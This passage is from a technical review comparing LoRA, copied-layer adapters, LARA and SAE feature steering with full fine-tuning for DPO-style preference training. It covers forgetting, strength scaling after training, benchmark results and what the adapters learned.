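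The learning rate is the best-supported explanation, because changing it alone removed a gap about as large as Feng and Yang's. It is unknown whether changing it would also close the gap on GPT-2. Aside from hyperparameter choices, overfitting can also make full fine-tuning do worse than LoRA, as Li and colleagues note.

None of the four comparisons in the table used DPO on a model with billions of parameters, so the claim that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in DPO depends on results from related methods and much smaller models.

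### How much each method forgets

Two models with equal scores on the new task can differ in what they have forgotten. Researchers usually measure forgetting by testing abilities that the model had before fine-tuning and that the new data don't cover.

The best-known result comes from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a 2024 study in which Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. They used continued pretraining and supervised instruction tuning, not preference training. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, adapters of rank 16 and 64 learned less than full fine-tuning in both kinds of training, and rank 256 matched it only in instruction tuning. But LoRA preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, as the title indicates.

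*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) disputes that reduced forgetting is an advantage of LoRA. Biderman and colleagues compared the methods at the learning rate that was best for the new task, but a lower rate can also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less. The newer study varied the rate and plotted learning against forgetting for each method, using the same optimiser as in pretraining. Full fine-tuning generally gave the better trade-off on GPT-2, and for each LoRA run there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had both learned more and forgotten less. When the study used only one rate per method, it reproduced the earlier result. These experiments also used supervised training.

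A third supervised study looked inside the weights. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (2025), Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base, a small encoder, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar accuracy. They then compared the weight matrices using the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

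Each part measures how much of the direction $v_i$ is in the input, multiplies that amount by the strength $s_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, LoRA added new directions that were nearly orthogonal to the pretrained ones, and Shuttleworth and colleagues showed that these directions cause forgetting. A new direction can overlap only slightly with each pretrained one, but it can't be orthogonal to all of them because together they span the whole space. RoBERTa-base uses vectors of 768 numbers, so a new direction spread evenly over the 768 pretrained ones has a cosine of only about 0.04 with each.

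This is consistent with the finding that LoRA forgets less on average, since the forgetting that does occur may still come mainly from the new directions. It also means that equal accuracy on the training task is weak evidence that two models will behave alike elsewhere.

The decoders that Alderete and colleagues trained to give reasons were about equally accurate on the original test with LoRA (82.7%) and full fine-tuning (82.6%). On a separate set of prompts, the LoRA models caught 88.4% of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 29.1% of the harmless ones, while the fully fine-tuned models caught 93.0% and wrongly flagged 34.2%. The fully fine-tuned models were more likely to flag both toxic and harmless prompts, which the original test did not reveal.

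There is less evidence on forgetting in preference training. Sun and colleagues report that PPO made LLaMA's answers less factual and that using LoRA largely prevented this. But another group trained the fully fine-tuned model, and for a different number of steps, so LoRA may not be the only reason for the difference.

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) tested DPO itself, with LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the model on one preference objective and then on a second, and checked how much of the first it retained. The second stage continued training the same adapter and used the model from the end of the first stage as its reference model. The table gives reward accuracy on the first objective, measured relative to the original model, so 50% means the model has learned no preference.

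| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | After first stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |

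The amount of forgetting depended on the objectives and their order. On Anthropic's data, later training on harmlessness erased most of the gain in helpfulness. The two objectives already conflicted in the first stage, where training on harmlessness alone lowered reward accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with a much stronger training signal, the model kept all of its gain in harmlessness through the second stage. There, training on helpfulness first also raised accuracy on harmlessness to 73.5%, before the model had seen any harmlessness pairs.

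Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives were nearly orthogonal during the second stage in every setting, including those with clear forgetting. This is evidence against their expectation that forgetting might occur because the second objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction to the first. Gradual drift or a difference in signal strength is a likelier cause, although they measured only the adapter's parameters.

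All these scores come from the probabilities the model assigned to fixed responses, and nobody judged what it would write. The experiment also had no full fine-tuning runs, so it can't show whether LoRA protected the first objective or made it easier to lose.

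## Adapters that add a layer or a correction between layers

LoRA changes what the model's existing weight matrices compute. Two newer kinds of adapter leave those matrices alone and add either a whole transformer layer or a small correction to the residual stream between layers. Their developers report that these adapters match established methods in DPO. Like LoRA, both let users turn the effect of preference training up or down afterwards.

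### A copied layer at the bottom of the model

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, copy a model's lowest layer, insert the copy below the original and train only the copy. At first the copy must pass its input through unchanged, or the model would write nonsense before training began. The results that a layer's attention and feed-forward steps add to the residual stream each come out of a final matrix:

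$$h' = h + W_{\mathrm{out}}\,a(h), \qquad \phi(h) = h' + W_{\mathrm{down}}\,b(h')$$

$a$ and $b$ stand for everything the two steps compute before their final matrices. Setting $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ to zero gives $\phi(h) = h$, so the copy initially leaves its input unchanged. The zeros in LoRA's matrix $B$ likewise make its correction zero at the start. The copy's other matrices keep the weights of the original layer. Filling the copy with random numbers instead lowered the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.7% to 20.0%.

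After training, the model processes each prompt along two paths. One runs through the copy and then the frozen layers, while the other skips the copy. If $e$ is the input embedding and $F$ the frozen layers, the next token comes from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, F(\phi(e)) + (1-\lambda)\, F(e)\big)$$

This is the DeRa mixture of the SFT model ($\lambda = 0$) and the trained one ($\lambda = 1$), except that one set of frozen weights produces both sets of logits. Merging the two paths in an early layer takes less computation but often made the model repeat strings such as "!!!!!".

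### Results against full DPO

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on the UltraChat dialogues, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, training either the layer adapter or all the weights. They tried several learning rates and betas and kept the best run. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the answers, so the scores aren't comparable with scores from other judges. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and the Arena-Hard figures are plain win rates.

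| Model and test | SFT | Full DPO | Adapter, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.55% | 8.38% | 4.75% | 9.13% | 8.64% | 7.15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Arena-Hard | 2.8% | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 2.83% | 11.44% | 7.28% | 11.53% | 12.71% | 12.01% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 2.0% | 11.6% | 6.9% | 11.0% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
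| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.42% | 25.20% | 14.19% | 25.74% | 30.69% | 30.99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 8.3% | 45.5% | 30.5% | 45.1% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 3.06% | 20.16% | 12.19% | 20.45% | 21.99% | 20.90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 3.6% | 26.2% | 14.0% | 24.4% | 29.8% | 34.3% |

For all four models, the adapter at $\lambda = 1$ scores slightly higher than full DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly lower on Arena-Hard, with no gap exceeding two points. With 500 prompts, an Arena-Hard win rate near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so these results show no clear difference in quality.

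However, the paper also has a better full DPO result for Qwen2.5-7B. The one compared here used a beta of 0.01, whereas the adapter used 0.005. At 0.005, full DPO scored 26.94% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.7% on Arena-Hard, slightly ahead of the adapter on both.

The adapter also seems to make Qwen2.5-7B's answers longer. Without length correction, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 25.8% with the adapter and 20.9% with full DPO, but the length-corrected rates were almost the same.

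### What changing lambda does

With a lambda of 0.5, the model scores between the SFT version and the trained one on every row of the table. Values above 1 often raise the win rate further, but by different amounts on the two tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, raising lambda from 1 to 2 almost doubled the Arena-Hard score but added only half a point to the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate. The uncorrected rate rose by three points, so longer answers probably account for some of the Arena-Hard gain.

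Mixing two complete models worked better at $\lambda = 2$ for the larger models. With the SFT model and the full DPO model, the length-controlled win rate was 28.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 36.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, six to eight points above the adapter. (The paper gives identical AlpacaEval 2 scores for this method on the two smaller models, probably a copying error.)

Raising lambda also had costs, which were clearest for Qwen2.5-7B. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

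| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | Adapter, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 | Full DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.43 | 8.17 | 8.21 | 8.48 | 8.51 | 8.21 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 | 7.80 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.2% | 77.8% | 72.7% | 69.0% | 65.5% | – |
| TruthfulQA | 56.4% | 57.3% | 58.4% | 59.6% | 61.1% | – |

At $\lambda = 1$ the second-turn score is 1.1 points below full DPO and below the SFT model. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about five parked cars. When it was then asked to list the car colours from last to first, it listed popular car colours in general. It answered correctly when the request began with "According to the above passage", so it could still use the earlier text but often didn't.

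Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn dialogues. This can't be the whole explanation, because full DPO used the same data and improved the second-turn score. Mixing the SFT and full DPO models at $\lambda = 2$ raised that score to 8.28. The smaller beta in the adapter run is another possible cause. On the other three models, the adapter at $\lambda = 1$ trailed full DPO by only 0.09 to 0.15 points.

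A second epoch of SFT on multi-turn dialogues raised the adapter's second-turn score to 7.39 at $\lambda = 1$, but the score still fell as $\lambda$ rose from 0.5 to 2. Another remedy is to lower $\lambda$ after the first turn. Second-turn scores ranged from 7.18 to 7.71 with $\lambda$ values of 0.5 to 2 for the first turn and 0 to 0.7 for the second.

The loss in mathematics was specific to Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 57.0% to 60.7% on GSM8K at $\lambda = 1$ and fell below its starting point only at $\lambda = 2$. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by about two points or less on either model. The gains on TruthfulQA may be inflated because some of its questions appear in UltraFeedback. The researchers didn't report these three benchmarks for full DPO, so it is unclear whether the adapter did more damage than full DPO would have.

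Lambda can also be negative. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that normally writes long solutions to mathematics problems and used SFT to train the adapter on short ones. On a 2024 competition, the original model solved 51.7% of the problems with about 10,600 tokens each. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it solved 42.9% with 8,700 tokens, and at $\lambda = 0.75$ it solved 11.3% with 700, so most of the change happened between these two values. At $\lambda = -0.25$, which pushes the model away from short solutions, accuracy rose to 55.0%, and the average gain over three benchmarks was four points.

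### The layer adapter compared with LoRA

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA at ranks 8 and 128. They tried two values of beta and two learning rates for every method, and the table gives the best run for each.

| Method | Trained parameters | Training time | Beta | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DPO | 7,264 million | 3 h 35 min | 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 26.9% | 46.7% |
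| LoRA, rank 8 | 19 million | 1 h 50 min | 0.01 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 22.0% | 41.5% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 308 million | 1 h 50 min | 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 25.0% | 42.5% |
| Layer adapter | 222 million | 50 min | 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 25.7% | 45.1% |

The layer adapter did about as well as rank-128 LoRA while training 28% fewer parameters in less than half the time. Rank-8 LoRA scored three to four points lower but trained less than a tenth as many parameters. The time advantage may depend on the software, because the gradient has to pass through all the frozen layers to reach an adapter at the bottom. The LoRA comparison includes only first-turn MT-Bench scores, so it doesn't show whether LoRA shares the adapter's second-turn weakness.

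These runs are also a rare direct comparison of LoRA with full DPO at 7 billion parameters. LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.0 points lower than full DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.2 points lower on Arena-Hard. These gaps suggest that full DPO is modestly better, but each figure comes from a single run, and the Arena-Hard gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

LoRA's best learning rate was again ten times that of full fine-tuning. At the full fine-tuning rate, rank-8 LoRA reached only 4.3% to 5.3% on AlpacaEval 2, no better than the SFT model. Rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and above also hurt LoRA. At a beta of 0.005 and a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, its win rate was 0.4%. The researchers tested no rates between $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so LoRA's best result could be slightly better than the table shows.

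The layer adapter and full DPO did best at the same settings. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest using the adapter to find a good beta and learning rate cheaply before a full run. Four adapter runs take about 3 hours and 20 minutes, compared with more than 14 hours for four full ones. The AlpacaEval 2 results behind this suggestion are as follows:

| Beta | Learning rate | Layer adapter | Full DPO |
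|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 25.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 17.5% | 25.2% |
| 0.01 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20.7% | 12.1% |
| 0.005 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 19.9% | 6.1% |

The same setting is best for both full DPO and the adapter, but the second-best setting for full DPO is the worst for the adapter. The adapter also tolerates the higher learning rate much better than full DPO does. Because the comparison covers only two betas and one model, it is weak evidence that a beta tuned on the adapter will suit full DPO in general.

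### Which layer to copy

Zhu and colleagues chose the bottom layer after training a few layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and freezing the rest. Training only the lowest layer gave a length-controlled win rate of 14.9%, and training the lowest three gave 16.4%. Training the top layer gave 4.0% and the top three 4.1%, barely above the SFT model's 3.1%. A change at the bottom can affect what every later layer computes.

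Chen and colleagues, by contrast, got the lowest held-out loss from LoRA in the middle layers and almost no improvement from the bottom ones. The two studies measured different things and trained different parameters. Zhu and colleagues also used one learning rate throughout and didn't test the middle layers, so their result shows only that the bottom layers did better than the top layers in that setup.

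Stacking several copies at the bottom did worse than using one. On Llama-3.1-8B, one copy reached 17.7%, two reached 14.3% and three reached 14.8%, all with the same settings. The single copy in the main results reached 20.5%, so better settings alone can add nearly three points.

Copying layers at the top can still work for safety training. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) copied the last two layers of Zephyr-7B and trained the copies with LoRA and DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. On StrongREJECT, a set of dangerous requests, the copied layers reduced harmful compliance by 86%, and the model kept 92% of its MT-Bench score. Ordinary LoRA reduced harmful compliance by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score.

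A small classifier was then added to switch on the copied layers only when a request looked unsafe. The model kept its full MT-Bench score of 7.07, compared with 6.37 for ordinary LoRA, but it was less safe than the LoRA model. It scored 0.11 on StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, compared with 0.04 for LoRA and 0.58 before training.

### The cost of running two paths

The two paths can share only the computation that comes before the first copied layer. Copying the last two layers therefore adds about 6% more computation, while placing a copy at the bottom means that every frozen layer has to process each token twice.

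The layer adapter also increases memory use during generation. A transformer caches vectors called keys and values for each earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them. Zhu and colleagues report that the adapter doubles this cache and reduces throughput, but they don't give a figure for the slowdown. For Llama-3.1-8B in 16-bit numbers, the cache takes about 1 GB for 8,000 tokens, so the adapter adds about 1 GB per conversation of that length.

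The layer adapter still needs much less memory than mixing two complete models, which requires a second set of weights of about 16 GB. Both methods need about the same amount of computation. If a user only wants $\lambda = 1$, the reference path contributes nothing and the software can skip it. The model then has one extra layer, which adds about 3% to the computation of a 32-layer model.

A user who has chosen another value can train a single model to imitate the mixed output. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, mixing its logits with those of a version others had improved with reinforcement learning. After 200 training steps at $\lambda = 1.5$, the new model solved 41.3% of the 2024 competition problems, compared with 37.5% for the improved version, and used slightly fewer tokens.

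### A low-rank correction to the residual stream

Lightweight additive residual adaptation (LARA), from July 2026, adds far less than a whole layer. Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, insert small modules at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. Each module reads the residual stream and adds a correction to it:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \gamma\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\, W^{\uparrow} W^{\downarrow}\, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)$$

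LN is layer normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard scale. The matrix $W^{\downarrow}$ reduces it from 1,536 numbers to $r = 128$, and $W^{\uparrow}$ expands it back. $W^{\uparrow}$ starts at zero, so the untrained modules do nothing. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 during training, and users can change it afterwards.

LARA's formula resembles LoRA's, but LoRA adds its product to an existing weight matrix. The residual stream passes from one layer to the next without any matrix multiplication, so LARA's correction has no weight matrix to merge into and always adds some computation, though less than 0.2% in this model.

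Ekin and colleagues compared LARA with LoRA at nearly equal sizes (2.39 million and 2.18 million parameters, respectively). They used length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5.0 and the frozen model as the reference.

| Measure on held-out UltraFeedback pairs | LoRA, rank 16 | LARA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Average reward margin | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| DPO loss | 0.666 | 0.763 |

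The paper concludes that LARA matches LoRA, but the held-out set had only 256 pairs. LARA's lead in accuracy is three pairs, or about 1.2 percentage points, and the standard error of each figure is about three points. In another experiment in the paper, a LARA preference adapter reached 64.0%, so LARA's result varied more between experiments than it differed from LoRA's.

Even the gain over the base model's 55% is uncertain, at about 1.7 standard errors if one treats the two figures as independent. The 55% must also have been computed directly from the response probabilities, because a model compared with itself has an implicit reward of zero for every response. It isn't clear that the other two figures were computed the same way.

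The loss is more direct evidence against parity. LARA's loss of 0.763 is worse than the 0.693 of an untrained adapter, although LARA's average margin is positive and larger than LoRA's. This can happen when a model strongly favors the wrong response in some pairs. Suppose beta times the margin is 3.2 on one pair and −2.0 on another. The average is 0.6, but the average loss is 1.08, because the loss on the second pair is 2.13. If both values were 0.6, the average loss would be 0.44.

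Training also included a supervised term with a weight of 0.1, and the paper doesn't specify whether the reported loss includes it. If it does, the loss can't be compared with 0.693. The supervised term could explain LARA's higher loss only if LARA predicted the text worse than LoRA by almost one nat per token, which would itself be a serious fault.

LoRA was also at a disadvantage because its adapters covered only the query and value matrices, two of the four attention matrices. Thinking Machines Lab recommends adapting every matrix, and rank 2 on all the matrices would have used about the same number of parameters. Both methods trained for 60 steps on 512 pairs at the same learning rate, with at most 128 tokens per response. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method might lower LARA's loss or raise LoRA's accuracy.

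No person or model judged the answers from either adapter, so the DPO comparison shows that LARA can learn something from preference pairs, but not that the two methods produce equally good answers. In a supervised test on code, the methods were close. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, fell from 5.34 to 1.70 with LARA and to 1.75 with LoRA. On general instructions, LoRA did better, with a perplexity of 6.74 against LARA's 7.50.

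LARA is more distinctive in that it can combine several adapters for each token. Ekin and colleagues kept seven on one model, including the preference adapter, and trained a small router to weight them. The preference adapter's accuracy stayed at 64.0%, while the six supervised adapters had perplexities 1% to 15% higher than when used alone. All seven took 33 MB, compared with more than 18 GB for six additional copies of the model. But seven LoRA adapters of the size tested would take about 31 MB, so the saving comes from sharing a frozen model and isn't specific to LARA.

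### Scaling an adapter after training

Ekin and colleagues present $\gamma$ as a form of control that methods such as LoRA don't offer, because a LoRA update has a fixed strength at inference. That is incorrect. LoRA's update can have the same factor:

$$W = W_0 + \gamma\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Hugging Face's *Helper methods*, part of the manual for its adapter library, describes a function that temporarily multiplies the strength of a trained LoRA adapter by any chosen number. *Reasoning-Oriented Post-Training and Inference-Time LoRA Rescaling for Audio-Dependent Question Answering* (2026) rescales a trained adapter by varying $\alpha$ while keeping the trained matrices fixed, and *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) tests trained adapters at strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. Merging a LoRA adapter fixes its strength, but anyone who keeps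 the original adapter can undo the merge or repeat it with another value.

LoRA scaling has also worked with DPO. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Oracle to Noisy Context*, trained a speech recogniser built on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used one LoRA adapter for SFT and another for DPO, with correct transcripts as the preferred responses and the model's own mistakes as the rejected ones. At full strength, the DPO adapter sometimes made transcripts less coherent and faithful, which they attribute to over-optimisation, so they ran it at quarter strength. At this setting, DPO lowered the word error rate on recorded talks from 5.47% to 5.17%, while further SFT on the same difficult examples raised it to 6.10%.

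Scaling doesn't require an adapter. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) takes the change in a model's weights from alignment training and moves the weights further in the same direction, which corresponds to a $\gamma$ above 1 and needs no additional training.

Scaling weights is cheaper than mixing logits because it takes only one pass through the model, but the two aren't equivalent. Suppose the logits change with $\gamma$ as $f_0 + \gamma a + \gamma^2 b$, where $a$ is the linear part of the effect and $b$ the curvature. Mixing the logits at $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ with $\lambda = \gamma$ gives $f_0 + \gamma(a + b)$. The difference is

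$$(\gamma^2 - \gamma)\,b$$

This is zero at 0 and 1 and $-0.25b$ at 0.5, but it grows to $2b$ at 2 and $6b$ at 3. Scaling an adapter therefore approximates logit mixing more closely when it weakens the adapter than when it strengthens it. The LARA experiments on code show that strengthening can work very badly. They compared the usual six modules with a single module at layer 14.

| $\gamma$ | Perplexity, six modules | Perplexity, one module |
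|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.34 | 5.34 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 2.34 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 7.31 | 2.72 |
| 3 | 219.37 | 5.51 |

At $\gamma = 2$ the model with six modules was already worse than the untrained one, while the single module still helped. Ekin and colleagues suspect that the effect accumulates across modules. That would fit the formula, since each module acts on a stream that earlier ones have changed, which adds curvature. They didn't vary $\gamma$ for the DPO adapter or judge the text it produced.

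The evidence that the approximation holds for $\lambda$ above 1 is better for logit mixing. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), who introduced DeRa in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, trained a summarisation model with reinforcement learning at a beta of 0.1. They compared mixtures at $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10 with models retrained at the corresponding betas. The win rates generally agreed, and both methods showed that a beta below 0.1 would have been better. In other tests, very large values of $\lambda$ made the text incoherent. Combining weights instead of logits also worked but gave poorer results.

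## Adapters that steer features and directions

The simplest correction to the residual stream is a fixed vector. Steering adds the same vector $w$ at one layer, for every prompt and every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and a negative value steers the model in the opposite direction. LARA's correction, by contrast, depends on the current residual stream. Contrastive activation addition finds a vector without training. It records the model's residual-stream activations at one layer on preferred and rejected responses, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

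A steering vector for Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, and reading them reveals nothing about which concepts the vector affects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers more readable directions. It is a small network, trained separately, that rewrites an activation $x$ as a long list of feature strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

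ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises the reconstruction error and, in the basic version, the sum of the feature strengths, so each activation becomes a sum of a few columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Each column is a direction in the residual stream, and many features respond to something recognisable, such as code syntax or flattery. A language model usually writes the feature descriptions, some of which are vague or wrong.

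### How FSRL steers features

Feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL) trains an adapter to choose, for each token, which SAE features to strengthen or weaken. Despite the name, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained it with the SimPO loss and no reinforcement learning. The language model and the SAE stay frozen. At layer 12, the steps are:

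1. The SAE turns the activation $x$ into feature strengths $f$.
2. The adapter computes one number per feature, $z = W_a x + b_a$.
3. A learned threshold $\tau_i$ removes small values: $v_i = \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\max(|z_i| - \tau_i,\, 0)$.
4. The new feature strengths are $\mathrm{ReLU}(f + v)$, and the change in strengths, multiplied by $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, goes back into the residual stream.

With a threshold of 0.1, a value of 0.5 strengthens a feature by 0.4, a value of −0.3 weakens it by 0.2, and a value of 0.05 does nothing. Because of the ReLU, the adapter can switch a feature off but can't make it negative.

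An extra penalty on $v$ keeps the number of steered features small. The trained adapter changed an average of 95 of about 65,000 features per token on Gemma-2-2B, and 58 of about 16,000 on Gemma-2-9B. Because $W_a$ needs a row for every feature, the adapter for the 2B model has about 151 million parameters, or 6% of the model, which is far more than a typical LoRA adapter. Training took 52 GB of memory and 50 minutes per epoch, compared with 93 GB and 105 minutes for full fine-tuning.

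Ferrao and colleagues also prove that, near any given input, FSRL has the same effect as a low-rank change to the next weight matrix, with a rank no higher than the number of steered features. LoRA applies one such change to all inputs, while FSRL applies a different one whenever the set of steered features changes. The proof therefore relates the two methods but doesn't show that an adapter at one layer can reproduce a fully fine-tuned model.

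### FSRL compared with full SimPO

Ferrao and colleagues trained FSRL on UltraFeedback prompts and compared it with full fine-tuning using the same loss. For the fully fine-tuned models, they trained the 2B model themselves and used a 9B model released by SimPO's developers.

| Model | Training | SimPO loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 6.99 | 30.1% | 55.8% | 53.5% |
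| Gemma-2-2B | Full SimPO | 2.19 | 50.3% | 61.4% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 42.0% | 56.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 6.09 | 33.9% | 61.0% | 75.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full SimPO | 2.74 | 58.2% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 43.7% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

The losses look high because these runs used a beta of 10 and a target $\gamma$ of 5. At those settings, a model that gives both responses the same log-probability per token has a loss of 5.01. On the 2B model, FSRL achieved 92% of full SimPO's reduction in loss. On the 9B model, its loss was lower than full SimPO's, though the two models came from separate projects.

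The benchmark results are harder to interpret. MMLU questions have four options, so the unmodified models' scores of 30% and 34% are close to the 25% expected from guessing. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports about 57% and 72% for the same two models. Something in the FSRL evaluation probably prevented the unmodified models from answering in the expected form, so the higher MMLU scores after training may only mean that the trained models used that form more often.

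The more worrying result is in school mathematics, where FSRL cut the 9B model's GSM8K score from 75.7% to zero, while full fine-tuning with SimPO kept it intact. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features useful for satisfying preferences overlap with those needed for reasoning. However, an adapter can reach a low preference loss without destroying mathematical ability. An earlier version of their 2B adapter reached a loss of 2.60 and still scored 44.1% on GSM8K. It used a different SAE, left out the ReLU in the last step and steered about 360 features per token.

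FSRL also made the models' writing much worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 8.5% to 1.0% for the 2B model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the 9B model. The 2B model's sample answers had words run together without spaces and clusters of formatting marks. SimPO's developers had warned of this kind of degeneration. Ferrao and colleagues blame the lack of a KL penalty, and report that lowering the learning rate didn't help much. They give no AlpacaEval results for the full SimPO models.

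The FSRL paper presents its method as a diagnostic tool rather than a competitor to full fine-tuning, which fits these results. It doesn't include a LoRA adapter for comparison, so it's unclear whether steering features reduces quality more than other small updates do. The only other lightweight methods it tests are fixed vectors made from average activation differences. The best of these lowered the 2B model's loss from 6.99 to 5.39, a much smaller drop than FSRL achieved. But those vectors weren't trained on the loss, so a trained fixed vector might have done better.

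### What the adapter learned from the preferences

FSRL acts only through SAE features, so researchers can undo its changes to a chosen group of features and measure how much the loss rises. Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned topics such as honesty, ethics, safety and refusal, while "style" features concerned presentation, such as punctuation, lists and layout.

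| Changes undone | 2B: features | 2B: loss | 9B: features | 9B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.58 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 11,143 | 2.63 | 2,920 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 15,391 | 5.12 | 1,889 | 3.21 |
| Both | 26,534 | 5.45 | 4,807 | 4.10 |

On the 2B model, undoing the style changes cancelled 58% of the total reduction in loss, and undoing the alignment changes cancelled 1%. On the 9B model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment on the 2B model and five to six times as much on the 9B model. Even if every misclassified feature had no effect, the ratios would still be about 22 and 3.

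Undoing both groups left more than half of the 9B adapter's reduction in loss intact, so that part came from features in neither group. Some of those features were probably stylistic too. A person who checked 300 of the 9B features considered 67 stylistic, and the classifier had labelled only 23 of those as stylistic.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not steer the style features. The 2B adapter's loss rose to 3.90, but the 9B adapter reached 2.62, almost as low as before, so the identified style features were helpful but not necessary on the larger model. TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.0 points on the 2B model and 0.7 on the 9B model, and win rates recovered slightly, to 2.9% and 5.6%.

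The most likely explanation is the preference data. If preferred responses tend to be better formatted, a model can lower its loss by changing its presentation, whether or not its answers become more honest. A reward model chose the preferred responses in this dataset, so the bias towards style could come from the reward model rather than from people. The result also comes from an adapter that wrote incoherent text, and a fully trained model that writes well may have learned something else from the same pairs.

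Other preference data bring out other features. *SparseRM* (2025) used SAE features of Gemma-2-9B to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. When the preferences were based on TruthfulQA, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct.

### Steering features without training a policy

DSPA, from March 2026, also steers SAE features according to the prompt, but it replaces gradient training with counting. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, use one SAE in an early layer to describe the prompt and another in a later layer to change the response. For each preference pair, they calculate the share of tokens on which each later feature is active in the preferred response, minus the same share in the rejected one. They collect these differences in a table:

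$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\, \Delta\rho_{j,k}$$

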